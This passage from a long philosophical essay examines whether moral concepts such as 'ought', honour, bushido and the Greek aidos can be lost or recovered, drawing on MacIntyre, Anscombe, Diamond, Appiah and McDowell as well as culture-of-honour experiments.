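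These people have records of science but very little understanding of it. They are worse off than scholars facing a tablet in an unknown script, who at least know that they can't read it. MacIntyre suggested that modern moral speakers are in the same position. In his view, they have inherited "duty", "virtue" and "rights" from different traditions, without the beliefs and practices that once connected each word to reasons, so their arguments about war or abortion never end. He called the result a "culture of emotivism", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. Emotivism is the theory that moral statements only express the speaker's feelings and influence other people's. MacIntyre thought the theory was wrong about what moral words mean but described fairly well how people had come to use them.

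MacIntyre's other main example comes from history. Sailors on Captain Cook's third voyage noticed that Polynesians were relaxed about sex but strictly forbade men and women to eat together. When the sailors asked why, they were told it was taboo, but they learned little more when they asked what "taboo" meant. About forty years later, in 1819, King Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii, and MacIntyre was struck by how easily he did it. MacIntyre inferred that the rules had once belonged to a view of how the world was ordered, and that the islanders had lost this view before the sailors arrived. *After Virtue, Chapter 9* (2025), a set of blog notes by johnnyphilosophy, explains that losing the background beliefs impoverishes the meaning of "taboo", but people go on using the word until, without a new justification, it eventually loses its power. MacIntyre asked why anyone should think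 differently of "good" and "right", and compared Nietzsche's role in Europe to Kamehameha's in Hawaii.

The example is weaker than it looks. A sailor who had spent only a few weeks among the people and understood their language poorly might easily have missed an explanation, or they might not have wished to give him one. Abolition also met armed resistance. The king's cousin Kekuaokalani fought for the old religion and died in battle before the end of 1819, and people rarely die for rules they find empty. The Hawaiian case does show that a system of prohibitions can fall quickly once a ruler turns against it, but it is much harder to know whether its central word had already lost its meaning.

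MacIntyre also used more than one model. He compared belief in human rights to belief in witches and unicorns, which would make statements about rights false, like statements about phlogiston. The taboo example is instead supposed to show that a word has lost its sense. Introducing a collection of essays on *After Virtue*, Angier concedes in *MacIntyre's After Virtue at 40* that MacIntyre's argument is sometimes brusque, and gives the treatment of rights as an example.

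### What a person has when she has a concept

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch thought modern moral language suffered more from a lack of concepts than from confusion. In *Against Dryness* (1961), she complained of "a general loss of concepts, the loss of a moral and political vocabulary". She wrote that people no longer had a detailed picture of the many virtues of human beings and societies, and needed more concepts to picture what they are. On this view, the remaining words can all still work, but they are too few and too crude for the difficulty of moral life and for how hard people are to understand.

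According to Lovibond (2020), in *The Elusiveness of the Ethical*, the American philosopher Cora Diamond treats Murdoch as an ally against the "departmental" conception of morality, on which ethics is one subject among others, with its own topics. In *Losing Your Concepts* (1988), Diamond opposes the view that having a concept means being able to tell which things fall under it. Her example is the concept of a human being. Someone who had only the biological term *Homo sapiens* could pick out the same creatures. Diamond thinks such a person would still lack the concept, because having it means being able to think about human life and what happens in it. Naming a child and holding a funeral are part of that life, but they do not help anyone identify which creatures are human.

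Teichmann stresses that Diamond also rejects the view that "human being" just means *Homo sapiens* plus a favourable evaluation. A biologist could be fond of the species without understanding why it matters to bury a stranger.

Diamond's point implies that understanding a moral concept is harder than the chastity example suggested. In that example, a reader showed that she understood chastity by judging cases that no text mentioned. Applying the word correctly is necessary for understanding the concept, but if Diamond is right, a reader could judge every new case correctly and still miss most of what the concept was for and why people cared about it.

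People can lose a concept in Diamond's sense without making any mistakes. *Cora Diamond on Ethics*, Just's review of essays on her work, discusses a passage in which Diamond extends the idea of friendship to whales. Diamond had supposed that one could befriend a titmouse but not a hippopotamus, and changed her mind after seeing films of whales with their Greenpeace rescuers. Just argues that no new fact about whale psychology forced this change. Someone who watched the same films and saw no possibility of friendship would not be misusing the word. Still, it makes sense to call one person's concept of friendship deep and another's shallow. A community's concept could presumably become shallower over several generations without anyone making an identifiable error.

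Counting words would also miss such a change. Teichmann makes a related point about people whom the writer John Berger described as deprived of the means to express their experience. The size of their vocabulary was only part of the problem, because even a small vocabulary can yield many sayings, jokes and metaphors that carry wisdom.

According to Just, David Cerbone, one of the contributors, starts from Diamond's essay and argues that some concepts are so fundamental to being human that nobody could lose them. Cerbone's main theme is hope, which Lear thought Plenty Coups had kept.

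### Losing confidence in a concept

Anscombe and MacIntyre describe the end result of losing a moral concept but say little about how the loss happens to a particular person. Queloz explains this. He thinks engaged use of concepts depends on confidence, a person's unhesitating sense that they are the right terms in which to think.

Confidence in a concept is different from confidence in a judgment. Aquarium visitors who read that a tank contains cannonball jellyfish will accept the category without question, though they may not be sure whether the thing drifting past belongs to it. A zoologist revising the classification may doubt the category itself. Confidence in a moral concept shows in feeling as well as conduct. A man who carefully avoids being rude but is never irritated when others are rude to him lives by the concept of rudeness less fully than someone who minds. Societies also have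 confidence in concepts, and pass it on through upbringing and trusted institutions.

Queloz thinks people are likely to lose confidence in a concept when it has alternatives, they know about them, and they see no independent reason to prefer their own. A completely isolated and uniform society would never meet these conditions and could live by its concepts without needing reasons for them, but few societies have been like that. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius appalled some Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, by asking what he would have to pay them to eat the bodies. He then appalled the Callatiae, who ate theirs, by asking what they would take to burn them.

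Knowing that others think differently does not by itself weaken our confidence in our own concepts. Nobody at Charlemagne's court had the concept of online privacy, because they had no internet. The concept of a human right is a more awkward case, because it came into wide use in its present form only in the 1970s and it is less obvious why earlier societies managed without it. A person may also learn that she holds her concepts by accident, as John Stuart Mill did when he remarked that the causes that made someone a Churchman in London would have made him a Confucian in Beijing. This need not trouble her if she then finds good reasons for them. Queloz thinks it is much more unsettling to look for such reasons and find only ones that already depend on the outlook they are meant to support, as when someone defends liberalism by appealing to a liberal idea of autonomy.

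Learning about the past can be especially corrosive to a person's own moral concepts, because it usually requires no decision. Someone who has to deal with neighbours who practise arranged marriage must decide what she thinks of it, and she will use her own concepts to do so. If she is only reading about a dead society, she is free to wonder why its members thought as they did, and then why she thinks as she does.

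Confidence comes in degrees, so concept loss does too. Concept loss depends chiefly on how much confidence people have in the concept, whereas a word becomes obsolete when nobody uses it any more. A society could have thousands of historians and lawyers who were expert in using the concept of blasphemy, but nobody who felt any reason not to blaspheme. By the definition used here, that society would have lost the concept, and Queloz adds that it might be better off. His distinction between engaged and disengaged use also suggests an answer to the phlogiston puzzle. A historian of chemistry who says what followed from the theory, but infers nothing about fire from it herself, is making disengaged use of the concept. It is still available to her even though it has disappeared from chemistry.

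Queloz's account fits "blasphemous" well but does not fit "ought" as Anscombe saw it. Her modern speakers are confident enough to feel guilty and give "I ought to" great weight, and they may never have considered an alternative, but the word has no definite meaning for them. Queloz's account also does not explain what happened to the Crow warriors, who understood counting coups and had not come to doubt their reasons for it. A word can therefore outlive engaged use of its concept because people no longer trust the concept, because their use of the word has become confused, or because changes in the world have left them no occasion to apply it. Only the first is a loss of confidence, so restoring confidence would not repair the other two.

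### Has the word just changed its meaning?

The most natural reply to Anscombe is that words change. If people use "ought" without thinking of God, perhaps it now expresses a secular concept and is no more mysterious than "goodbye", which began as "God be with you". Conant quotes the philosopher Peter Winch, who pointed out that a usage does not necessarily become unintelligible when the circumstances behind it disappear. It may just need a different understanding, which requires looking at how people use it now. R. W. Beardsmore gave two examples in which "ought" has nothing mesmeric about it. A trade unionist ought to respect a picket line because he belongs to the union, and a doctor ought to answer a night call because the rules of the profession require it.

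Conant accepts all of this but denies that it counts against Anscombe. She was criticizing one particular use of "ought", in which it expresses an absolute verdict with no law or judge behind it, and she never said that the word had lost all meaning. To refute her, a critic must show either that this use is coherent or that modern speakers and philosophers do not use the word this way. The example of the doctor's "ought" shows neither, because that "ought" rests on rules that anyone can look up.

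That defence works, but it narrows Anscombe's claim and means she needs evidence about how people actually speak. Teichmann, who is on her side, thinks that a confused use gives a word a confused meaning, so it matters little whether one says that the moral "ought" has an odd sense or none. He also suggests how an observer might recognise the confusion. If people argue well about other things, but beg questions and change the subject whenever a favourite piece of vocabulary comes up, the problem is probably the vocabulary rather than their intelligence. His examples include "elitist" and "best practice" as well as "morally ought". The test is sensible, but it would need a control, because people may also argue badly about morality simply because it is difficult and they care about the answer.

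### Was the old background ever needed?

Another possibility is that "ought" survived the decline of belief in divine law because it had never depended on that belief. *The Philosophy and History of the Moral 'Ought'* (Irwin, 2023) argues this from medieval and early modern texts. Thomas Aquinas distinguished what the law constrains a person to give from what a person owes "out of the rightness of virtue". Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian of the sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, held that when God's law forbids something already bad, it adds a special obligation to a duty that existed without it. Both men fully believed in divine law, but neither took "ought" to mean "is commanded by God". They thought that people ought to obey God's commands, which would be an empty claim if "ought" had that meaning.

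Irwin also doubts that there is a special moral sense of "ought" to explain. He imagines two friends telling Albert that he ought to look after his health. One reminds him that he wants to be a snooker champion, and the other that his young children depend on him. The first reason is prudential and the second is moral, but the friends seem to be answering the same question.

This is the most damaging objection to Anscombe, because it concerns her history rather than her reasoning. Her defenders could say that Aquinas and Suárez were professionals whose work was to draw distinctions, and that ordinary churchgoers may well have understood every "ought" as a divine command. That may be true, but Anscombe gave no evidence about churchgoers. As things stand, "ought" is a poor example of a moral word that has lost its concept. Her reasoning about "criminal" and "verdict" still holds for words that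 did depend on an institution, so whether a word has outlived its concept has to be settled separately for each word.

MacIntyre's larger thesis also requires that moral language was once in good order, just as real science worked well before the disaster that left his imaginary scientists in their pitiable state. Yet medieval Christians disagreed about whether actions are right independently of God's commands, a question at the foundations of ethics, and they did not settle it. If unending disagreement is a symptom of catastrophe, then moral language was already damaged in the period MacIntyre treats as orderly. Laidlaw (2016), writing about the anthropology of ethics, argues that MacIntyre's gloomy conclusion about modernity does not follow from his best ideas and that the two are worth separating.

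The idea most worth keeping is that some moral words depend on particular practices, and that people can keep using them with feeling after those practices end. Historians can test this without assuming a golden age, but they need a word whose supporting practice ended recently enough for them to compare how people used the word before and after. "Honour", which outlived the duel, is a much better test case than "ought".

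## What happened to honour when honour societies declined?

British gentlemen stopped fighting duels in the mid-nineteenth century. Scholars still disagree about whether the concept of honour disappeared along with duelling, turned into something else or survived. Some psychologists think experiments in a university hallway show that it survived.

### How an honour code works

An honour code determines who deserves respect and how a person can lose it. It works only among people who accept the rules and recognise one another as peers. *Trolls Without Borders*, an article on online aggression, quotes the psychologists Leung and Cohen as saying that "honor must be claimed, and honor must be paid by others". The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers, in *The code of Honour*, notes that moral philosophers have usually treated honour as a state of a person's conscience, much the same as having nothing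 to reproach oneself with. A castaway could keep his honour in that sense but not in Leung and Cohen's, because nobody else would be there to grant it.

Other people give honour, so they can also withhold it. An insult is therefore a test. A man's peers go on treating him as an equal if he answers as the code requires, but if he lets the insult pass, they conclude that anyone may insult him and begin to treat him accordingly. A young Crow warrior had to win his standing by forcing recognition from enemies, whereas a European gentleman mostly had to defend a standing he already had.

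### One duel, step by step

In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea. Wellington was trying to pass a bill to let Catholics sit in Parliament. Winchilsea, who opposed it, published a letter saying that the duke had supported a new Protestant college in London only as a cover for bringing Catholicism into the state.

The letter accusing Wellington of deceit could insult his honour only if the public read it and thought that such an accusation touched a gentleman's honour. The writer also had to be his equal in honour. Gentlemen did not duel with grocers, so if a grocer had written the letter, Wellington could have ignored it or taken him to court.

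Wellington asked for an apology, didn't get one, and sent a challenge. Each man then needed a second, a friend of suitable rank. The seconds first tried to settle the quarrel. If that failed, they arranged the duel and could vouch that it had been fair. Wellington chose Sir Henry Hardinge, a member of his own government, and Winchilsea chose the Earl of Falmouth. They met in Battersea Fields with a doctor present. Wellington fired and missed, perhaps on purpose, and Winchilsea fired into the air. Falmouth then produced a written statement of regret, which Wellington refused to accept until it contained the word "apology".

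Winchilsea could have apologised days earlier and avoided the duel. But a man who apologised when challenged looked frightened, whereas one who had stood still while somebody shot at him could admit he was wrong without looking like a coward. For the duel to settle the quarrel, society then had to treat both men as gentlemen again and the matter as closed.

The authorities also played a part, by ignoring duels. New Humanist's *The Honour Code* uses the English duel as an example of something legally banned yet customary. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah notes that Wellington's duel with Winchilsea broke English common law, canon law and Christian teaching, and went against the duke's own inclinations. According to a review of Appiah's book in The New York Review of Books, if Wellington had killed Winchilsea, he would have faced trial before the House of Lords and would at least have had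 to leave the cabinet.

The duel is no longer a real option in Britain, and it is as far beyond recovery as planting a coup-stick. Two Londoners could go to Battersea with pistols, friends and a doctor, but nobody would think that either had cleared his name. Most readers can still understand what Wellington was doing when he fought his duel there, but it is unclear how much of honour disappeared with duelling.

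### Berger: honour gave way to dignity

The sociologist Peter Berger thought that honour had almost entirely disappeared along with honour societies. In his 1970 essay *On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor*, he compared honour with chastity, because a person who claims to have lost either one now gets amusement rather than sympathy. His best evidence was that most of his contemporaries, he wrote, could not understand an insult as a real injury. Under American law, too, a person who had been insulted but could show no material damage had no case.

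Berger explained this by a change in how people relate to their social roles. In a world of honour, a knight or a mother learns who they are by filling the role well, so disgrace in the role is a loss of self. Dignity belongs to what Berger, in a passage quoted in *Teaching Honor and Dignity*, called "the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms". A beggar has as much of it as a duke, and no insult can take it away. Once institutions began to change so fast that people experienced their roles as costumes, honour lost its basis and dignity replaced it.

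Many writers have since repeated the idea that dignity replaced honour. According to a Wellesley College page, the consequence for manners is that people should avoid both giving and taking offence, since everyone has value regardless of reputation. Berger regarded the discovery of human dignity as a real gain, but he thought people would not indefinitely tolerate institutions in which they could not recognise themselves, and he expected honour to return in a new form.

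A rival explanation blames the First World War. *The Honor Code* (2013), a review of Appiah in the philosophy journal *Mind*, calls this the standard explanation. On this account, honour drove young men and their countries into slaughter on an unacceptable scale, and intellectuals have held it in disrepute ever since. People who turned against honour because of the trenches understood it very well but stopped endorsing it, whereas Berger's contemporaries, if he described them correctly, would have had trouble seeing what there was to endorse.

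He probably overstated that. His essay explains honour in a few pages to readers who supposedly cannot grasp it, and it seems to have succeeded. He had good evidence only for a loss of engaged use in the law and among roughly the people who wrote and read sociology.

### Appiah: honour was redirected

In *The Honor Code* (2010), Appiah asks why duelling stopped within a generation or so, after critics had attacked it for centuries on moral and rational grounds with almost no effect. Princeton Alumni Weekly reports that he noticed the same pattern in Chinese footbinding, where every moral appeal failed until China's national honour seemed to be at stake. His third case was the Atlantic slave trade. According to Kirkus Reviews, his thesis is that the arguments against these practices were already well known, and what changed was people's idea of honour.

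The duel had been useful to gentlemen partly because it set them apart from everyone else. When men of lower rank took it up, it lost that use, and the popular press found it funny. "It was the increasing vulgarity of the duel that finally made its wickedness perspicuous", Appiah writes, in a sentence quoted by Barnes & Noble's *The Honor Code*. Cartoonists were already mocking the code in Wellington's day. In 1844 the British army changed its regulations to say that honourable men could properly apologise for an insult and accept an apology for one. The reformers still appealed to officers' sense of honour but changed what it required.

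Appiah thinks the concept of honour survived, but who is entitled to it has changed. He treats modern dignity as a descendant of honour, a claim to respect that everybody now has by birth, whereas Berger thought dignity had displaced honour. Appiah also thinks that people still need respect from others and that codes of honour can be turned to good purposes.

Vulgarity cannot fully explain why the duel died out in England. In France and Germany, middle-class men, including journalists, politicians and university students, also took up duelling in the nineteenth century, yet it flourished there until 1914. Something else must have made the English ready to laugh at it. The centuries of argument against duelling that supposedly had no effect may have done so, since ridicule works best on people who already half suspect that they are being absurd.

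An English gentleman of 1860 arguably had only part of the concept. He had peers and could lose his standing among them, for example by cheating at cards. But if someone called him a liar, he was no longer obliged to risk his life in response. That obligation had made the code a test of courage, and it had disappeared or weakened. "Changed" seems a better description of the concept than "died" or "survived", provided that one says what was lost.

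### Sommers: bring it back, with limits

The American philosopher Tamler Sommers (2018) argues in *Why Honor Matters* that societies lost something valuable when honour declined. He thinks that by relying only on Enlightenment liberalism, the United States has become a home for the cowardly, the shameless and the alienated. In his view, honour encourages courage, integrity and solidarity, which a society without it has to find elsewhere. He acknowledges the harms of honour, including feuds and the killing of women, but responds that honour systems flourish "only when they're effectively contained" (quoted by Farnam Street).

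Sommers's most practical example is restorative justice, in which the victim of a crime meets the offender and has a say in what happens next. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Why Honor Matters, by Tamler Sommers* explains the appeal by contrasting it with ordinary courts, which treat a crime as an offence against the state and put great weight on consistent sentences. Restorative justice treats the crime as an offence against a person and accepts that similar crimes may have different outcomes. It lets the victim answer the insult without violence, in front of people who matter.

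Sommers doesn't think the concept is dead anywhere. He points out that most societies in history have sided with honour, and that the exceptions are Western, educated and rich. He therefore wants to make honour respectable again where educated people have lost confidence in it. This is plausible for courage and solidarity, but less so for the personal answer to an insult, because a mediator who keeps order has taken over what a man of honour was supposed to do for himself. Wellington would have recognised an apology made in mediation, but he might not have seen why Winchilsea should be allowed to make one without the risk of a duel.

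### Insulting people in a hallway

If Berger was right about the insult, insulting a modern person should have little effect. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reported three experiments that tested roughly this. The subjects were white male students at the University of Michigan, some of whom had grown up in the American South. The researchers believed that southern honour came from herders who had settled a frontier with little law. Herds are easy to steal, so their owners needed a reputation for being dangerous.

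Each student carried a form down a narrow corridor. A man working at a filing cabinet slammed the drawer, bumped the student with his shoulder, called him an "asshole" and left through a door. Students in the control group walked the same corridor undisturbed.

In the first experiment, with 83 students, observers judged 85% of the insulted southerners to be at least as angry as amused, compared with 35% of the northerners. The students then had to finish a story in which a man makes a pass at another man's fiancée. Of the insulted southerners, 75% wrote a violent or threatening ending, compared with 20% of southerners who had not been bumped. The insult made no significant difference to the northerners' endings.

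The second experiment, with 173 students, measured hormones in saliva. Cortisol, which rises with stress, went up 79% in insulted southerners and between 33% and 42% in the other groups. Testosterone went up 12% in insulted southerners and 4% to 6% in the others. In the third experiment, with 148 students, a man six foot three and 250 pounds walked down the middle of the corridor, which was too narrow for two people to pass. Southerners who had not been insulted gave way when he was nine feet away. Insulted southerners kept going until he was about three feet away. Northerners gave way at around five feet if insulted and six if not.

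Southerners who had been insulted in front of a witness guessed that the witness now thought them less manly, but their opinion of their own manliness did not change. This finding bears directly on what honour is, because they thought they had lost other people's regard.

The results are more mixed than textbooks suggest. *Social Psychology Textbook audiT*, a 2019 post on the Replication Index blog, rechecked the original figures and found that the southerners' greater anger was not statistically significant, the hormone effects were barely significant, and only the corridor confrontation gave a strong result. Cohen and colleagues also reported several measures on which the insult made no difference, including how strong an electric shock the students said they would take. More than twenty years after the experiments, the post's author knew of no attempt to repeat them.

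*A Bumpy Train Ride* (IJzerman, van Dijk and Gallucci, 2007) reports one variant of the original experiment. On a local train between Amsterdam and Rotterdam, an accomplice bumped into male passengers and said "Hey, watch it!" The researchers asked each man how much he cared about honour, using items such as "My honor is my reputation", instead of assuming that people from one region cared more. Men who cared a lot looked much angrier after the bump than men who cared little, about 6.0 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale. But the accomplice bumped only 21 men, and the study provides no evidence about the American South.

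Kim and Guerzhoy looked for the same habit in a Reddit forum where people argue about their opinions (*Observing the Southern US Culture of Honor Using Large-Scale Social Media Analysis*, 2024). They used versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to sort users by region and detect personal attacks. Southerners started fights about as often as everyone else, but when they replied to a personal attack, they attacked back 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.6% for other Americans. The gap is small, and Kim and Guerzhoy had to guess where users lived from matching usernames on another site, but responses to an attack are where we would expect an honour code to make a difference.

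In the largest study, *Migration and the Persistence of Violence* (2025), Larsen, Lenz and Mikkelborg used death certificates to follow white Americans who moved to another state. People born in states where murder was common in the 1930s remained more likely to be murdered wherever they went. By about 1960, Kentuckians who had moved to Ohio and Indiana were dying violently at nearly three times the rate of locals. In a separate survey, migrants from high-murder states were more likely to say that a real man doesn't back down and to rely on family rather than the police.

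Roughly half of the difference in risk between birth states persisted among migrants around 1960, but only about 30% did in 2000–17, so whatever migrants brought with them is weakening. Around 1960, the difference appeared in larger groups of migrants but hardly at all in smaller ones. The researchers call that result suggestive at best, but it is what we would expect if honour depends on the regard of peers, because a lone Kentuckian in a northern town has nobody who will think less of him for walking away.

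None of these studies shows that people have kept the whole concept. A rise in cortisol is only a reaction, but the survey answers come closer to engaged use, since "a real man doesn't back down" is a reason a person can give his son. On balance, the evidence suggests that one part of honour, the need to answer an insult, has survived in weakened form among people who would never think of fighting a duel. Lopez (2024), in *Beyond the Dichotomy*, replaces the division into North and South with a score for every state, which fits a concept that has faded unevenly.

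### Counting moral words in books

Another way to look for lost concepts is to count how often words appear in books from year to year, which anyone can do with the millions of books Google has scanned. Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, did this for American books of the twentieth century. They tested ten general words, including "conscience", "decency" and "dignity" (Doll, 2012), and found that such words had become rarer. Of fifty words for particular virtues, 74% had declined significantly. "Bravery" fell by 65% and "gratitude" by 58%, according to figures repeated in Christianity Today's *The De-moralization of American Culture*.

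*Twentieth century morality* (Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam, 2019) tracked 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007, a longer list and a longer period than the earlier study's. Basic moral words such as "good" and "bad", along with words about purity and sin, became rarer until about 1980 and then recovered strongly. Words about loyalty to one's group rose through most of the century, and words about fairness showed no trend. The researchers' summary in The Conversation, *Changing morals*, also reports growing attention to care and compassion since the 1980s. The psychologist Michael Prinzing calls the popular story of moral decline "perhaps overstated", which is fair, since the story depends so much on which words one counts and the year the count ends.

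Even a real and lasting fall in a word's use would not show that people had lost the concept. "Humbleness" fell by 55%, but its synonym "humility" has always been more common, and a writer who says that a soldier had guts has the concept of bravery without using the word. "Character", one of the Kesebirs' ten words, can also mean a person in a novel. The figures are shares of all the words printed, so they also drop when publishers produce more chemistry textbooks.

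Above all, a count can't distinguish engaged from disengaged use. A history of duelling adds thousands of instances of "honour" to the total, though its author may think duelling was idiotic. A family in rural Kentucky whose sons learn never to take an insult adds none, unless someone writes about them. Counts may still show how often readers come across a concept and so have a chance to pick it up. Newer methods may do better. Ramezani and colleagues (2026) have built a system that reconstructs when particular concepts took on moral meaning, which at least goes beyond measuring frequency.

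### Bushido, a code composed after the samurai

Japan seems to be a case where honour was recovered. In the 1870s the new government abolished the privileges of the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, and forbade them to wear swords in public. Within forty years, Japanese schools and barracks taught bushido, "the way of the warrior", and foreigners admired it as the ancient soul of the nation.

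The historian Oleg Benesch, in *Inventing the Way of the Samurai* (2014), argues that most of bushido was new. In the 1880s many Japanese regarded the former samurai as relics. The first important modern discussions of bushido began at the end of that decade and drew a good deal on European ideas. Ozaki Yukio, a politician who had spent time in England, admired the English gentleman, saw him as a descendant of the medieval knight, and wanted Japan to have an equivalent. Victories over China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 then made people eager for a native explanation of Japanese success.

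*Bushido: The Soul of Japan*, published around 1900, made the word "bushido" famous abroad. Nitobe Inazo, a Quaker from a samurai family, wrote it in English in the United States and often compared bushido to European chivalry. In Japan, the philosopher Inoue Tetsujiro promoted a harder version centred on absolute loyalty to the emperor. The British scholar Basil Hall Chamberlain complained in 1912 that bushido was a recent fabrication and that no dictionary before 1900 contained the word. He overstated the case, because the word occurs in texts from the seventeenth century, and warriors had cared about their reputations and written rules for their households. But they had no single code that all of them knew by that name. *Hagakure*, the early eighteenth-century book that many readers now take for the samurai's manual, had few readers outside one domain until the twentieth century.

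Modern bushido, strangely, reached the top two of the four grades without reaching the one below them, an understanding of what earlier warriors had valued. Millions of people treated it as a source of reasons for themselves, some of them died for it, and for several decades a whole state arranged education around it. Yet the life of a medieval samurai, Bernard Williams's example of an outlook that is no longer a real option, remained as far out of reach as before. A retainer from 1650 who visited a barracks in 1940 would have recognised the sword but been puzzled to see a farmer's son wearing it. He had owed his own loyalty to a lord, and the emperor had been a distant figure in Kyoto.

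The Crow who took up the Shoshone Sun Dance knew where it came from. The makers of modern bushido also borrowed, from England among other places, but told their students that they were returning to something old. A code that people believe their ancestors lived by is harder to question than one they take up as new, because doubting it looks like disloyalty. It also becomes hard to point out that the ancestors did not live by it. Bushido's part in the war had discredited it, but Benesch finds that writers in Japan and abroad soon revived it in other versions after 1945. It was easy to adapt, partly because so little of it had ever depended on the samurai.

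## Can someone outside a vanished way of life understand its moral concepts?

The promoters of modern bushido misread the warriors they claimed to follow, and historians have since corrected many of their mistakes using older texts. But some argue that texts alone cannot teach a moral concept, because people learn it from others who live by it. If so, nobody can learn the concept once the last of those people has died.

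The ancient Greek concept of *aidos* is a good test of whether outsiders can understand a vanished moral concept. Translators usually render it as "shame", "respect" or "modesty", but none of these fits everywhere. In the *Iliad*, the Trojan commander Hector has recklessly lost much of his army. Standing outside the city walls, he says he feels aidos before the men and women of Troy, because some lesser man will say that Hector trusted his own strength and ruined his people. He would rather face Achilles, even if it kills him. "Shame" works well enough there. But earlier in the poem, Agamemnon lets the warrior Diomedes choose a companion for a dangerous mission and warns him not to let aidos make him pass over the best man for a worse one of higher birth. Here aidos would be deference to rank, since Diomedes has done nothing to be ashamed of. The classicist Douglas Cairns (2015) compares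 the two passages in *Some Thoughts on Shame (aidôs)*. Scholars know about aidos only from Greek writing and, to a much smaller extent, Greek art.

### The argument for a barrier

The argument has four steps.

1. No value-neutral description picks out all the things a thick concept applies to.
2. A person can therefore extend the concept to new cases only if she grasps its evaluative point, that is, what matters to the people who use it.
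3. People get that grasp from others who live by the concept and correct their mistakes.
4. Once all of those others are dead, nobody can get it.

If every step holds, vanished thick concepts are unrecoverable at the grade of understanding, and later people have nothing but the record.

This argument begins with the philosopher John McDowell, who in 1981 imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who does not share its outlook. McDowell accepted that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some neutral respect. But he pointed out, in a passage Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*, that there may be no neutral way of "grouping just such items together", however many of the community's examples the outsider has. She would then have no idea how to apply the concept to a new case.

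Suppose her list comes from Homer. Hector stays outside the walls. Agamemnon warns Diomedes not to choose a companion by rank. Captains shout at retreating soldiers to be ashamed, an example Mancini (2024) gives. Lycaon, a captured Trojan, clasps Achilles' knees and begs for aidos and pity, and Achilles kills him anyway. The physical actions in these scenes have nothing in common. The outsider can begin to see why the scenes belong together once she notices that, in each, concern for people's standing with one another restrains someone, or might.

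According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDowell seems to have meant that someone masters a concept when they can apply it correctly in new cases and notice their own errors. If a thick concept were a neutral description with an evaluation attached, an outsider could master it in this sense without understanding the evaluation. McDowell thought this was impossible, so he concluded that thick concepts can't be separated into a description and an evaluation.

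McDowell did not claim to have proved that neutral descriptions always fail. Väyrynen notes that McDowell set out only to remove a prejudice against the idea, and that the strongest conclusion he has seen anyone openly defend is that it is true for all we know. Väyrynen adds that, for all he knows, it may equally be false. McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A pupil who has learned "add two" from examples may reach 1,000 and continue with 1,004 and 1,008, sincerely believing that he is doing the same as before. No finite set of examples forces one continuation on a learner, which helps explain why correction by other people matters. But "add two" is not a moral concept, so any difficulty here would affect learning of every kind.

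### Is a description plus an attitude enough?

McDowell was attacking a view held by R. M. Hare. According to *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument*, Hare and the American philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that to apply a thick concept is to say that a thing has certain purely descriptive qualities, and that one approves or disapproves of it because of them. On this view, a historian could recover a dead concept by first working out the qualities and then noting the attitude.

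Aristotle seems to have done both jobs for aidos. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he defines it as a kind of fear of dishonour. He says people praise it in the young, who live by their feelings and make many mistakes, but not in their elders, who should not be doing anything that calls for it. But "dishonour" is not a neutral word. To use the definition, a reader has to know what Greeks found dishonourable, which is a large part of what she wanted to learn. It is also hard to see what Lycaon's plea has to do with Achilles' fear of dishonour.

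The Greeks' attitude toward aidos was not constant either. They normally admired it, but Agamemnon thinks it would be a mistake on Diomedes' part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts*, many philosophers think this kind of variation is common among thick concepts, since some occasions call for rudeness, for example. A note reading "the Greeks approved of this" would therefore need many qualifications, and only someone who understood aidos quite well could write them.

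Hare's successors have a better version of his view. Stephan Burton suggested that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description and the evaluation are still separate parts of the meaning, but the description does not determine which instances are bad. An outsider who knew only the description would call too many things selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a view like Burton's survives McDowell's argument. But the barrier argument needs only the claim that nobody can apply the concept by description alone, and Burton's view accepts that claim. Settling whether thick concepts have separable parts would therefore not necessarily settle whether an outsider can learn them.

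Simon Blackburn, who introduced the term "shapeless" for concepts without a neutral pattern, attributes the difficulty to people's reactions. Ramírez Calle explains in *Between Non-Cognitivism and Realism in Ethics* that, on Blackburn's view, speakers project their own responses onto things. Blackburn wrote that someone who judges cases by bad standards may be a bad moralist but "need not be confused". This view makes the historian's task look more manageable, because people can study reactions they do not have. For example, a man with little sense of humour can learn what makes his wife laugh, though this will probably take years of observation.

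Väyrynen thinks that the absence of a neutral pattern, if it is real, is not specific to values. It may be impossible to say what all pains, or all beliefs, have in common without using psychological words. Many terms also apply differently in different contexts, so a remark that is rude at a funeral may be acceptable in a pub. We should not expect a fixed formula for such words even if they were purely descriptive. By this reasoning, a classicist who cannot define aidos in neutral terms has no special reason to worry.

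Väyrynen's point seems right to me as far as it goes, one might say, but the carpenter has sat on chairs.

A person learns the word "chair" by seeing chairs and hearing other people talk about them. Someone can learn a concept this way without a formula, given enough examples and some correction, so the argument depends on whether a dead community can still provide these.

### Following a concept without sharing it

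In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, Williams agreed with McDowell that there is no reason to expect a neutral equivalent for every thick concept, because how people apply a concept to new cases depends on the interest behind it. But he denied that only people who share that interest can follow the concept. An "insightful observer" can anticipate how a community will use it, and even join in discussions about it, while holding different values. The observer has to grasp the concept's point in imagination, because he cannot treat it as a strange way of sorting neutral facts. Wilde could have used "blasphemous" in this disengaged way.

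Williams explains the observer's position with an example from school slang. Suppose pupils call one of their buildings "Weeds", and only pupils may properly use the name. A visitor who says "Robertson is at Weeds" will be taken for a pupil or told off. But he can say that Smith said Robertson was at Weeds, and that what Smith said is true. A moral concept is a harder case because the visitor has no word of his own for the same things. Still, a visitor who can use the phrase "what they call aidos" intelligently understands how the community uses the word, though he cannot use it himself.

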